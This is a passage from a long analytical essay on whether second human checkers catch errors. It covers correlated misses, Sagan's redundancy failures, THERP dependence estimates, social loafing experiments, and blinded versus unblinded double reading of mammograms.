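Skitka's crew experiment couldn't show whether the two students in a pair missed the same events, because only the pilot pressed the buttons. Reliability engineers would consider that overlap the most important thing to measure, because in their view a second checker helps only to the extent that they catch what the first one misses.

### Two checkers whose misses are unrelated

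If two people each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, the second misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so both miss 9% of all errors. A third person of the same ability would reduce that to 2.7%.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) uses these figures to explain the appeal of double checks in mammography and baggage screening. She warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent, because most know someone else is doing the same job, and knowing this can change how hard they look.

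But the 9% figure can be wrong even if neither person knows that the other exists.

### Why some errors get past everyone

The proof comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as those that control aircraft, more reliable by having programmers write several versions separately, then running the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

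By difficulty they meant the share of all possible versions that would fail on a given input. For reviewers, it is the share of people in the pool who would miss a given error. If that share is *d*, two reviewers picked at random both miss the error with probability *d*². Averaging *d*² over all the errors gives

joint miss rate = (mean miss rate)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance is zero only when all errors are equally difficult. Otherwise, the joint miss rate is higher than independence predicts.

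Suppose that half the errors in a document are easy, with each missed by 10% of reviewers, and half are hard, with each missed by 70%. The mean miss rate is 40%, so if misses were independent across all errors, two reviewers would both miss 16% of them. Instead, they both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, an average of 25%. This equals the square of the mean miss rate plus the variance in miss rates (0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25).

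Even though nobody in this example is lazy or defers to a colleague, the second reviewer does worse than expected because the first has already found most of the easy errors. Hard errors make up half the errors in the document but seven-eighths of those the first reviewer missed. A second reviewer who would normally miss 40% of errors therefore misses 62.5% of those left. A third reviewer would bring the joint miss rate down to about 17%, compared with about 6% if the reviewers' misses were independent.

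Even rare shared failures can matter a great deal when the aim is very high reliability. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable. On about 99% of inputs, no version failed, and on each of the rest, at most a tenth of versions failed. Having five versions vote cut failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions had failed independently, the cut would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching their target of less than one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

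A majority vote is also more likely to be wrong than a single reader when more than half the pool gets a case wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly. If those mammograms were equally difficult, at least two out of three such readers would be right only about 10% of the time. Letting any one reader flag a mammogram avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

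These results describe pairs picked at random, and a particular pair may do much better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two software versions may fail on entirely different inputs. A manager who knows what each reviewer tends to miss could therefore choose two who complement each other. Training may reduce that advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Teaching two reviewers the same checklist could likewise improve both but leave them prone to missing the same errors.

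### How a shared aid changes what is difficult

An automated aid makes the problems it reports easier to notice, but people stop looking for the ones it misses, so those become harder to notice. An aid can therefore lower a person's average miss rate while widening the differences in difficulty between problems, which reduces the value of adding a second person with the same aid.

Skitka's comparison of students with and without a monitoring aid gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The aided students made fewer errors overall, but their errors were concentrated in the 12 events when the aid failed. They got about 6% of the other 88 events wrong. Nearly all of the unaided students' errors were on those 88.

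If these students were paired but worked separately, and all events of one type were equally difficult, both members of an aided pair would get the same event wrong about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 2.9% for an unaided pair. The aid would therefore make the pair worse even though it made each student better. Modest variation in difficulty among the ordinary events could reverse that order, but the estimate still suggests that much of an aid's advantage for one person can disappear when there are two.

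### Sagan's three ways that redundancy fails

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to guards. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

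A common-mode error is a single fault that makes all the components fail. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000, a plane with one engine is lost on 1 flight in 1,000. With two engines, losses fall to about 0.8 per 1,000, because nearly all of them now come from catastrophic failures. With three, they rise to about 1.2. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

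With guards, the equivalent danger is that a new recruit is secretly working for the attackers. An extra reviewer is seldom so dangerous, although one who can edit a document may introduce an error after everyone else has finished. More often, reviewers make a common-mode error because of something they share. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Donald Norman (2004) describes a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, where an accident destroyed them together. Two pilots who rely on the same faulty warning can likewise make the same error.

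Sagan calls social loafing in this setting "social shirking." He thinks engineers overlooked it because redundant machine parts are unaware of each other, while people know they have a backup. According to Cymek and colleagues, he calculated that if each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, a team of two or three does better than one person, but reliability declines as the team grows and eventually falls below that of someone working alone.

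The result depends on what the 15% means. Suppose that one person working alone catches 90% of problems, and that each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If their misses are otherwise independent, two people together catch about 94%, and so do three. Four catch 91% and five catch 83%, which is worse than one. If each added colleague instead lowers everyone's current rate by 15%, the team does best with four members and does worse than one person only once it has eleven. In this calculation, loss of effort can cancel the benefit of extra people, but the team size at which this happens depends on how much effort people lose, which experiments have measured directly.

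Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and he thinks fewer reviewers might have had a better chance of finding the fault. That's possible, but a single accident can't establish it. The fault may have been so hard to see that 100 diligent people could have missed it.

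Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup seems to make them safe. A passage that Farnam Street reprints attributes the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to overcompensation. Each joint in the booster rockets had two seals, the second a backup for the first. The night before the launch, managers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, initially supported a delay because of the cold, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, so the backup had the same weakness as the first seal.

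Others blame pressure to launch, or a culture in which engineers had come to accept warning signs as normal. A department that adds a second reader can make the same kind of mistake if it expects the first reader to work faster. The second reader may still catch errors, but the department uses part of the benefit to read more images rather than to miss less.

Sagan's critics accept that redundancy can fail but question how often it does. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes several of their objections. Yellman thinks Sagan overstated the dangers. Apostolakis doubts that adding guards is redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole group's job. This objection applies less to double reading, where each radiologist can examine the whole image.

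Ghaffarzadegan also built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Common-mode error made security fall as the number of guards rose, and social shirking made the effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. However, he assumed that hiring more guards makes infiltration more likely, so the simulation shows what follows from Sagan's premises without testing them.

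### Putting a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate how much one human failure raises the chance of another. The most widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. An analyst first estimates *k*, the probability that someone would fail a task if nothing earlier affected it. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close together two tasks are in time and space. Each level has a formula for the probability of failing the second task after failing the first.

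The table applies these formulas to two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors. It uses the formulas as they appear in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026).

| Level of dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first missed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 40% | 16% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 43% | 17% |
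| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 49% | 19% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 70% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% |

The earlier example of easy and hard errors, with a joint miss rate of 25%, falls between moderate and high dependence. The Dutch second readers caught about a third of the cancers that the first readers missed, which is close to high dependence if they were as skilled as the first readers. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible, so this doesn't mean that the radiologists influenced each other.

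The formulas are less precise than they look. Each one raises the independent probability by a fixed share of the gap between it and certain failure, which is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Yang and Park report that these percentages had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The result also depends heavily on which level the analyst chooses. For the two reviewers in the table, changing the level from moderate to high raises the joint miss rate from 19% to 28%.

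Yang and Park tried to estimate the percentage from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. They give eight example pairs of actions, with estimates from 20% to 100%. But each estimate is based on only one or two students who failed both actions. For the two pairs estimated at 100%, three students in total had failed the first action. Each student also performed both actions, so the results show how one person's errors are linked and are weak evidence about two people checking the same work.

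Yang and Park found that dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions took place in different areas of the control interface. They call the analysis preliminary, and suggest that sharing an interface may itself link the errors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gives more weight to causes in a newer model, which considers how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

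### A test with planted errors

An organization can measure how dependent its reviewers are by planting errors and checking which ones each reviewer finds. Suppose a military headquarters puts 40 errors into staff products drafted by a language model. Some are claims that the source reports contradict, and others are important reports missing from the draft. Two reviewers check all the documents separately, and each finds 24 of the errors.

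Suppose two reviewers each find 24 of 40 errors. If their misses were independent, both would find about 14 of the same errors, and together they would find about 34. If they instead have 21 errors in common, they find only 27 together, because each finds just three that the other does not. The second reviewer then catches only 3 of the 16 errors the first missed, and the pair misses 13 of the 40, or 32.5%, about twice the 16% that independence predicts.

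With the same individual scores, the two reviewers could have found anywhere from 24 errors between them to all 40.

Yang and Park give a formula that places the result on THERP's scale. If the first reviewer missed *w* errors and both reviewers missed *m* of them, the degree of dependence is (*m* − *wk*) / (*w*(1 − *k*)). With *m* = 13, *w* = 16 and *k* = 0.4, the degree of dependence is about 69%, between high dependence (50%) and complete dependence (100%).

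Chance is very unlikely to explain so much overlap. If all the errors were equally difficult and the reviewers independent, they would share 21 or more finds only about once in 50,000 tests. The exact degree of dependence is much less certain, because catching 3 of 16 is consistent with a long-run rate from about 7% to 43%. Forty errors are also too few to detect mild dependence, since independent reviewers could easily share from 12 to 17 finds.

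The test also can't show why the reviewers missed the same errors. The language model's fluent draft may have misled them both, or those errors may be hard to spot in any document. The headquarters could check by giving similar reviewers the same errors in drafts written by people. If the overlap were just as large, the model's prose would probably not be the cause. Testing ten or more reviewers would also help, because the share who miss each error is a direct estimate of how hard it is to spot.

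Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Whoever plants them has to think of them first, so the test is likely to leave out mistakes that nobody on the staff would recognize. Every reviewer would miss those mistakes, so leaving them out makes the joint miss rate look too low.

Reviewers may also be more alert during a test, especially if they know about it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. Cymek describes how airports try to counter it by inserting fake images of weapons and other threats into baggage screeners' X-ray scans. A headquarters could plant a few errors across months of ordinary work, which would give a more realistic miss rate than planting 40 in one sitting. The headquarters would have to remove the planted errors before the documents reached the commander.

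The headquarters should also count how often each reviewer objects to a correct statement, because someone who marks every sentence as doubtful will find every planted contradiction. It should record how serious each missed error is, because a pair that misses 13 misspelled place names has done less harm than a pair that misses one false report of an enemy brigade's position.

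## Whether people check less when a partner is checking too

Defenders of two-person checks assume that each person looks about as carefully as they would alone, while sceptics suspect that each relaxes because the other is there. People who put independence first think effort is only part of the problem. Researchers have tested the first two views by recording how often people check a machine when they believe they have a partner.

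### How a partner can change effort

People tend to put less effort into shared tasks, even simple ones like clapping or pulling on a rope. This is called social loafing. The psychologists Karau and Williams think it happens because people work hard on a shared task only if they expect their own effort to affect the result. Loafing should therefore be worst when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner performs well, and when both people do the same work. When two people watch one automated system, they do the same work by design, and often nobody can tell who checked what.

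Two other effects work in the opposite direction. In social facilitation, the mere presence of another person makes people try harder, at least on simple tasks they have practised. In social compensation, people try harder to make up for a partner who is doing badly.

Suppose someone working alone would check 80% of a machine's decisions, and two partners choose what to check independently. With facilitation, each partner would check at least 80%, and together they would cover at least 96%. If they loafed and each checked only 55%, they would cover about 80% together, the same as one person alone. Loafing would have to be this severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second person, so evidence that people loaf doesn't by itself show that pairs are useless.

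Compensation is harder to predict because it depends on what each person believes about the other. If the machine rarely fails, a careless partner looks much like a careful one, so neither person has a reason to make up for the other.

### Cross-checks in a simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied these effects since 2007, mostly with a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Domeinski and others (2007) and Manzey and others (2013) told some participants that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation and others that they were working alone. According to Cymek and colleagues, participants with a supposed crewmate checked the automation significantly less and were more likely to make omission errors. Cymek also cites the 2007 experiment as evidence for compensation, in which a partner's poor performance can make people try harder.

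Neither experiment compared the combined performance of two partners with that of one person. Participants who worked alone also performed so well that a pair could have done only slightly better.

Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once for about 48 minutes. They solved subtraction problems to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled reaction chambers. In each of 144 trials, the system displayed a diagnosis of one chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on two readings, but they had to start within five seconds, before the chamber disappeared.

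The researchers told some participants that they shared the monitoring job with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's joint performance counted. If one partner found an error, both would get credit, but the other would not see an alert. The partners had met at the start, but a partition separated them and the researchers told them not to talk.

Participants who believed they had a partner made an average of 84.56 full cross-checks in the 144 trials, compared with 112.28 for those working alone. The researchers then combined the partners' records and counted a trial as checked if either partner had fully checked it. Pairs checked 125.00 trials by this measure, not significantly more than participants working alone.

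As the session went on, lone participants checked slightly more, while those with partners checked slightly less. The pairs clearly did better only in the first two of the 12 blocks of trials, and their advantage was close to zero for most of the rest. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue over a full working shift.

Participants with partners knew they shared responsibility for the monitoring, but they did not report significantly less motivation than those without partners. A supervisor may therefore not detect loafing by asking staff whether they are still trying hard.

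### How much the pairs still gained

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, but their averages suggest that loafing removed about half of that benefit. One person alone left about 32 trials unchecked, and a pair left 19, which is 40% fewer. If two people had each checked as often as the lone participants and had chosen their trials independently, they would have left about seven.

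The experiment was too small to establish much more. The published statistics are consistent with pairs checking anywhere from about six fewer trials than one person to about 31 more. That range includes both no benefit and the full gain of 25 that two people would achieve by working hard and independently. The true range is probably wider, because the researchers seem to have entered each pair's score twice, once for each partner. The evidence that individuals checked less is stronger, though the size of that effect is also uncertain.

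Poor coordination may have mattered as much as low effort. Two partners made about 169 full checks between them, enough to cover all 144 trials, but they checked about 44 trials twice and left 19 unchecked. If they had been free to divide the trials, they could have checked every one without working harder. But dividing the work would end the redundancy, because each trial would then depend on one person.

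Participants with partners may have checked less because they sensibly spent more time on the other two jobs, for which they were solely responsible. The researchers recorded performance on those jobs but did not report it. In a later experiment that Cymek describes, people who checked a partner's work reduced their effort without putting more into their other task, which makes this explanation less likely.

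The experiment also did not test social facilitation properly. The lone participants seem to have worked in the same room as other people, so the mere presence of others would have affected both groups. A second pilot might do more to keep the first one alert when the first would otherwise be alone in the cockpit.

### Expecting individual feedback

The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that measured both. She again compared people working alone with people working in pairs, but this time she told some pairs to expect an evaluation of the team's performance only, and others to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

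People in the team-only group made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Two partners in this group together did no better than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

Two partners can find more failures than one person working alone, even if each finds 25% fewer than they would alone. If a lone monitor finds 60% of failures, the partners find 45% each, and together they should find about 70% if their misses are independent. If a lone monitor finds 90%, the partners find 67.5% each and about 89% together, slightly less than one person alone. Under the same assumption, the pair does better only when a lone monitor would find less than about 89%. The pairs in the experiments did no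 better, which suggests that the lone participants were already very good, that partners tended to miss the same failures, or that the experiments were too imprecise to detect a modest gain.

Even moderate loafing could make a partner useless where one person already catches nearly everything. The same amount of loafing could still leave a partner useful in a task like mammography, where one person misses a third of the problems.

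Participants expected the feedback only after the session, so they couldn't have used it to improve their technique. Expecting it seems to have worked by making them feel their own effort would count. This fits the theory that people loaf when nobody can identify their contribution.

In Cymek's experiments, the prospect of feedback brought people with partners up to about the level of people working alone. This is compatible with the NASA study, in which making solo pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors, because a solo pilot has no partner to rely on and so there was no loafing for accountability to remove. The prospect of feedback may preserve the value of a second person without making either person less prone to automation bias than they would be alone.

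An employer using this remedy would need to know what each person caught. That is difficult with real errors, because nobody may ever learn about an error that both people missed. Planting errors would help, because the employer could then tell each person which ones they found. The 2018 experiments don't show how long the effect would last once feedback became routine, or whether people would keep trying if the feedback never had consequences.

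### When the partner is a robot

People may also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received images that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects.

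The researchers scripted the robot, Panda, to mark every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment but miss five of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and students working with Panda found 3.30, so having the robot as a partner raised the miss rate from about 15% to 34%.

The students with Panda seemed to try as hard as the other group. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small window across them to bring each part into focus, so the researchers could record how much they searched and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and took about the same time, roughly 19 seconds per image at first and 11 seconds later. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort. The researchers think the students with Panda kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

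If that is right, click counts in the plant experiments may understate loafing, because someone can open both readings without taking them in. It also suggests that employers should base individual feedback on the errors people find, since feedback on the number of checks might only encourage more clicking.

The evidence for this hidden form of loafing is fairly weak, however. The difference in detection reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test, which checks for a loss but not a gain. This choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted a loss, but a two-sided test would put the result just short of significance. An earlier experiment they cite found the reverse pattern, in which people filling gift bags alongside a robot tended to report less effort but performed no worse.

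The comparison also can't separate social loafing from ordinary automation bias. Only one group had marks to rely on, so the students with Panda may have missed defects because a reliable aid hadn't marked them. The researchers would have needed a third group, which saw the same marks but thought of them as a tool's output, to show that thinking of Panda as a teammate mattered. Practice could also explain the difference, because by the last quarter the students working alone had spent an hour finding defects themselves, while the others had seen every defect already marked.

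### Partners who could not talk

In the 2016 plant experiment, partners could not talk, whereas pilots and control-room operators normally can. Talking could reduce loafing, because people would soon notice if their partner never mentioned a reading. It would also let partners agree on who will check what. But it could make their judgements less independent, since someone who hears that a reading looks normal may not check it.

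In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to identify misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. This counts against the idea that the Berlin pairs would have done much better if they had worked together more closely. But the study compared two kinds of pairs, so it doesn't show whether either kind would be more accurate than one person. It also doesn't show whether the collaborating pairs did worse because the partners tried less hard or because they influenced each other.

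Evidence from other tasks does little to settle how far these results generalize. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and reported that none found two people better than one at detecting errors. Two of the studies concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four involved proofreading and visual search. The aviation and chemical manufacturing studies probably include the NASA crew experiments and some of the Berlin experiments, so the review adds less independent evidence than nine new studies would. Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which people inspected images one after the other, later found a clear advantage for pairs.

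### Whether professional accountability would help

Pilots and nurses have reasons to try harder than students earning course credit. A mistake by a pilot or nurse can kill people and end the person's career, and people tend to loaf less when they value the task. Many pilots and nurses also have to sign for the checks they make, which makes each person's contribution easier to identify.

Other features of professional work probably increase loafing. Professionals often have skilled colleagues, and people loaf more when a partner performs well. Professionals also work for much longer than 48 minutes at a time, without an experimenter nearby. Cymek and her co-authors on the robot study point out that loafing is hard to produce in a laboratory because participants know someone is watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers say that motivation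 tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. That is reasonable to expect, but their experiment did not measure it.

A signature may also provide less accountability than it seems to. When two nurses sign for a dose, each can assume the other did the calculation, and they share the blame if the dose is wrong. Cymek cites interview studies in which researchers warned that double-checking medicines can reduce individual responsibility, and that staff may neglect the second check under time pressure or defer to a senior colleague.

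Hospitals provide the closest thing to field evidence. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as high quality. Only one of those three found that double-checking reduced errors. However, staff did not consistently follow the double-checking rules, so the review partly measures the effect of requiring a second check that staff don't always carry out properly.

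Loafing could explain some of those skipped checks, but so could a shortage of staff. A response to the review, PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, describes lack of time as a recurrent theme in failed double checks. If nurses skip checks because they have no time, giving them individual feedback would do little to help.

A second check can help professionals catch errors when they carry it out. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarizes a 2018 experiment by Douglass and others, in which emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. The nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time with a single check and every time with a double check. They caught an error in calculating the dose from the patient's weight 9% of the time with a single check and 33%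 of the time with a double check.

Both improvements are larger than expected from two nurses working independently, who at the single-check rates would catch the wrong vial about 79% of the time and the dosing error about 17% of the time. The second nurse may have made the first more careful, as facilitation predicts, or the nurses may have worked out the answer together. Chance could also account for part of the difference. Two nurses still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors, so a second nurse was much more useful for an error visible on a label than for one that required a calculation.

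The simulation suggests that professionals working in pairs do not inevitably loaf, but it can't show how they behave in the last hour of a night shift. To find out, a hospital could record how long nurses spend on each check, randomly assign some doses to one nurse and others to two, and count the errors that reach patients. Without such evidence, PSQH's advice to reserve double checks for the most dangerous steps seems sensible. Nurses who countersign every dose soon learn that nearly all are correct. Checking only the riskiest doses would give them more time for each one and more reason to think that the check will matter.

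## Whether the second reader should see the first reader's answer

A nurse double-checking a dose can look at the figure a colleague has written down, or calculate the dose separately and then compare the two. The nurse may try equally hard either way, but only a separate calculation gives an answer the colleague has not influenced.

According to Cooper and colleagues, European breast screening guidelines used to recommend blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision, but the latest version recommends it only for research. Supporters of blinding think a second reader who knows the first answer will tend to copy it. Others think hiding the answer wastes useful information and creates false alarms.

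### What unblinded readers copied in England

Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the records of 1,119,191 women who attended screening at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The second reader was normally blinded at 14 centres and unblinded at 23, and six centres used a mixture. The software blinded second readers by replacing the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". All disagreements went to arbitration.

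If the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, unblinded second readers also recalled her in 74.7% of cases, compared with 69.8% for blinded readers. If the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference. Second readers recalled 2.32% of these women when unblinded and 2.33% when blinded.

Unblinded readers therefore seem to have followed their colleagues' decisions to recall women but not their decisions to clear them. This may be because a recall is much more informative. First readers clear about 95% of women, so a colleague's decision to clear one adds little to what the second reader already expected. A recall is rare and suggests that something on the image is worrying. Second readers may also be reluctant to dismiss a colleague's suspicion in case the woman has cancer.

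If so, seeing the first answer made English readers worse at rejecting false alarms but no worse at finding what the first reader had missed. The cancer counts fit this interpretation, since the programme detected about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women that the first reader had not flagged, whether or not the second reader was blinded.

Copied recalls matter because they bypass arbitration. Suppose the first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. If the second reader independently clears her, the case goes to an arbitrator, who may recognize the shadow as harmless. If the second reader instead copies the recall, most centres send the woman straight to further tests. Across all screens, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded. If copying explains the whole difference, about 2,200 of the 39,407 women whom first readers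 recalled under unblinded reading missed arbitration because of it.

### Whether blinding reduced false alarms

After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer under blinded reading and 20.6% under unblinded reading, which is about 3.5 and 3.9 false alarms per cancer, respectively.

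However, blinding may not have caused this improvement. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. They may have acted differently when they knew a colleague would see their answer, or the centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients.

The first readers' behaviour could explain the whole difference in recalls. For every 100 women the first readers recalled, the centres finally recalled about 78 in both groups. If arbitrators would have dismissed many of the recalls that second readers copied, this figure should have been higher under unblinded reading.

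However, the lower recall rate with blinding persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, screening history, and differences between centres and second readers. It also persisted among the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, where differences between centres should matter less. But these analyses did not adjust for how readily the first reader recalled women, which could still explain the lower rate.

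The evidence for copying itself is stronger. Second readers at unblinded centres did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, as would be expected if they were simply more inclined to recall women. First readers at those centres recalled more women, so their recalls probably included more doubtful cases, which would tend to make second readers agree with those recalls less often, not more.

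Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. The programme detected cancer in 0.88% of women under blinded reading and 0.86% under unblinded reading. Sensitivity, which also accounts for cancers that appeared within three years of screening, was 82.4% and 82.6% respectively.

### A different result without arbitration

Blinding seemed to matter more in the Netherlands. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, studied 87,487 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. The programme alternated between blinded and unblinded reading each month for two years, and recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. Alternating within one programme is better than comparing centres that chose different methods, because the patients and readers should be much the same in both sets of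 months.

The two readers' joint sensitivity was 83% in the months when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's answer and 76% in the months when they could see it. For every 1,000 women, blinded reading found 0.9 more cancers at screening, and 0.6 fewer appeared between screening rounds. The difference in cancers found at screening could be due to chance if taken alone, but the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

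Blinding also led to 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women, or almost four false alarms for each extra cancer found. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that blinded reading led to about three more needle biopsies per 1,000 women screened. More than two of those three found no cancer, according to the figures Cooper and colleagues cite from that study.

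The Dutch and English results conflict on what unblinded second readers copy. In a programme without arbitration, copying a recall does not affect the outcome, because the woman will be recalled anyway. If the Dutch first readers behaved the same way every month, the lower recall rate in unblinded months must have come from second readers who cleared women they would otherwise have recalled. Dutch second readers therefore seem to have copied first readers' decisions not to recall, which English second readers did not do.

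The rules on disagreement may explain this. An English reader who disagrees with a colleague's "no recall" is only asking for a third opinion. A Dutch reader who disagreed sent the woman for tests on their own authority, and may have hesitated knowing a colleague had seen nothing wrong. Neither study measured how readers used the first answer, so this explanation is untested.

Arbitration also affects how much blinding can achieve. Klompenhouwer's team later asked a third radiologist to arbitrate the Dutch disagreements retrospectively. Cooper and colleagues report that this step would have reduced recalls under blinded reading from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also sensitivity from 83% to 76%. The arbitrator would have dismissed enough real cancers to cancel the gain from blinding. Real arbitration might do better, because a radiologist arbitrating old cases knows that no patient depends on the answer,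 but it could still dismiss cancers that blinding had helped to find.

### Deferring to a more experienced colleague

The effect of seeing the first answer may depend on who gave it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people in north-east Scotland. The second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. A third reader arbitrated disagreements.

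In Scotland, second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were than with those who were less experienced. A difference in skill can't easily explain this, because two people reading independently should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. The effect of order suggests that junior readers were looking at their senior colleagues' answers and deferring to them. The correlation between agreement and the first reader's advantage in experience was moderate (0.40), and the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first reader's answer.

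de Vries and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients. Pairs who agreed more often did not detect fewer cancers or recall more women. But this is weak evidence of safety, because some pairs had read little more than a hundred cases and their detection rates ranged from zero to 31 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers also had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so they could not count what both readers had missed. They acknowledge that a harmful effect may exist.

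### Inspectors who saw a partner's marks

The screening studies recorded readers' decisions but not how hard they looked. Cymek measured both in two experiments with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 grainy images for the letter E, which stood for a cancer, and had to ignore the letter F, which stood for a harmless lookalike. One image in ten contained an E. As in the circuit-board experiment, the images were blurred except inside a window that participants moved, so Cymek could track where they searched. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

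In the first experiment, neither inspector in a pair could see the other's marks. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for people working alone. People in pairs did not search less than people working alone, so there was no sign of social loafing. Each person in a pair found slightly more targets than a person working alone, although that difference may be due to chance.

The pairs' misses were also close to independent. First inspectors found about 50% of the targets and second inspectors about 46%. If their misses had been fully independent, they would have found about 73% together, only slightly more than they did. This is partly because the partnership was fictional: the computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards. The participants could influence each other only through knowing that a partner existed.

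The pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 seconds for one person, and raised about twice as many false alarms, although these were rare in both groups. Some of the pairs' advantage may come from the extra time. Cymek did not test whether one person with 15 seconds per image would have done as well as two people with eight seconds each.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw red marks that they thought came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to identify every target in the first three-quarters of the experiment and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%.

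On these numbers, pairs did about as well unblinded as blinded. But the second experiment was an easy test of unblinded checking. The scripted partner never marked anything wrongly, so second inspectors could not copy false alarms, which seems to be the mistake English radiologists made. The partner also went from finding every target to finding none. Inspectors can notice when the marks stop, and second inspectors did search slightly more of each image in the last quarter. They would not get that signal from a partner who kept marking most targets but missed one in ten.

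Cymek also calculated the pair scores by adding the first inspectors' real finds to those of second inspectors who had seen no marks in the last quarter, so the scores did not come from real unblinded pairs. If the second inspectors had seen the real marks, they might have concentrated on the unmarked areas and found more, or relaxed and found less.

### When a reliable partner makes people check less

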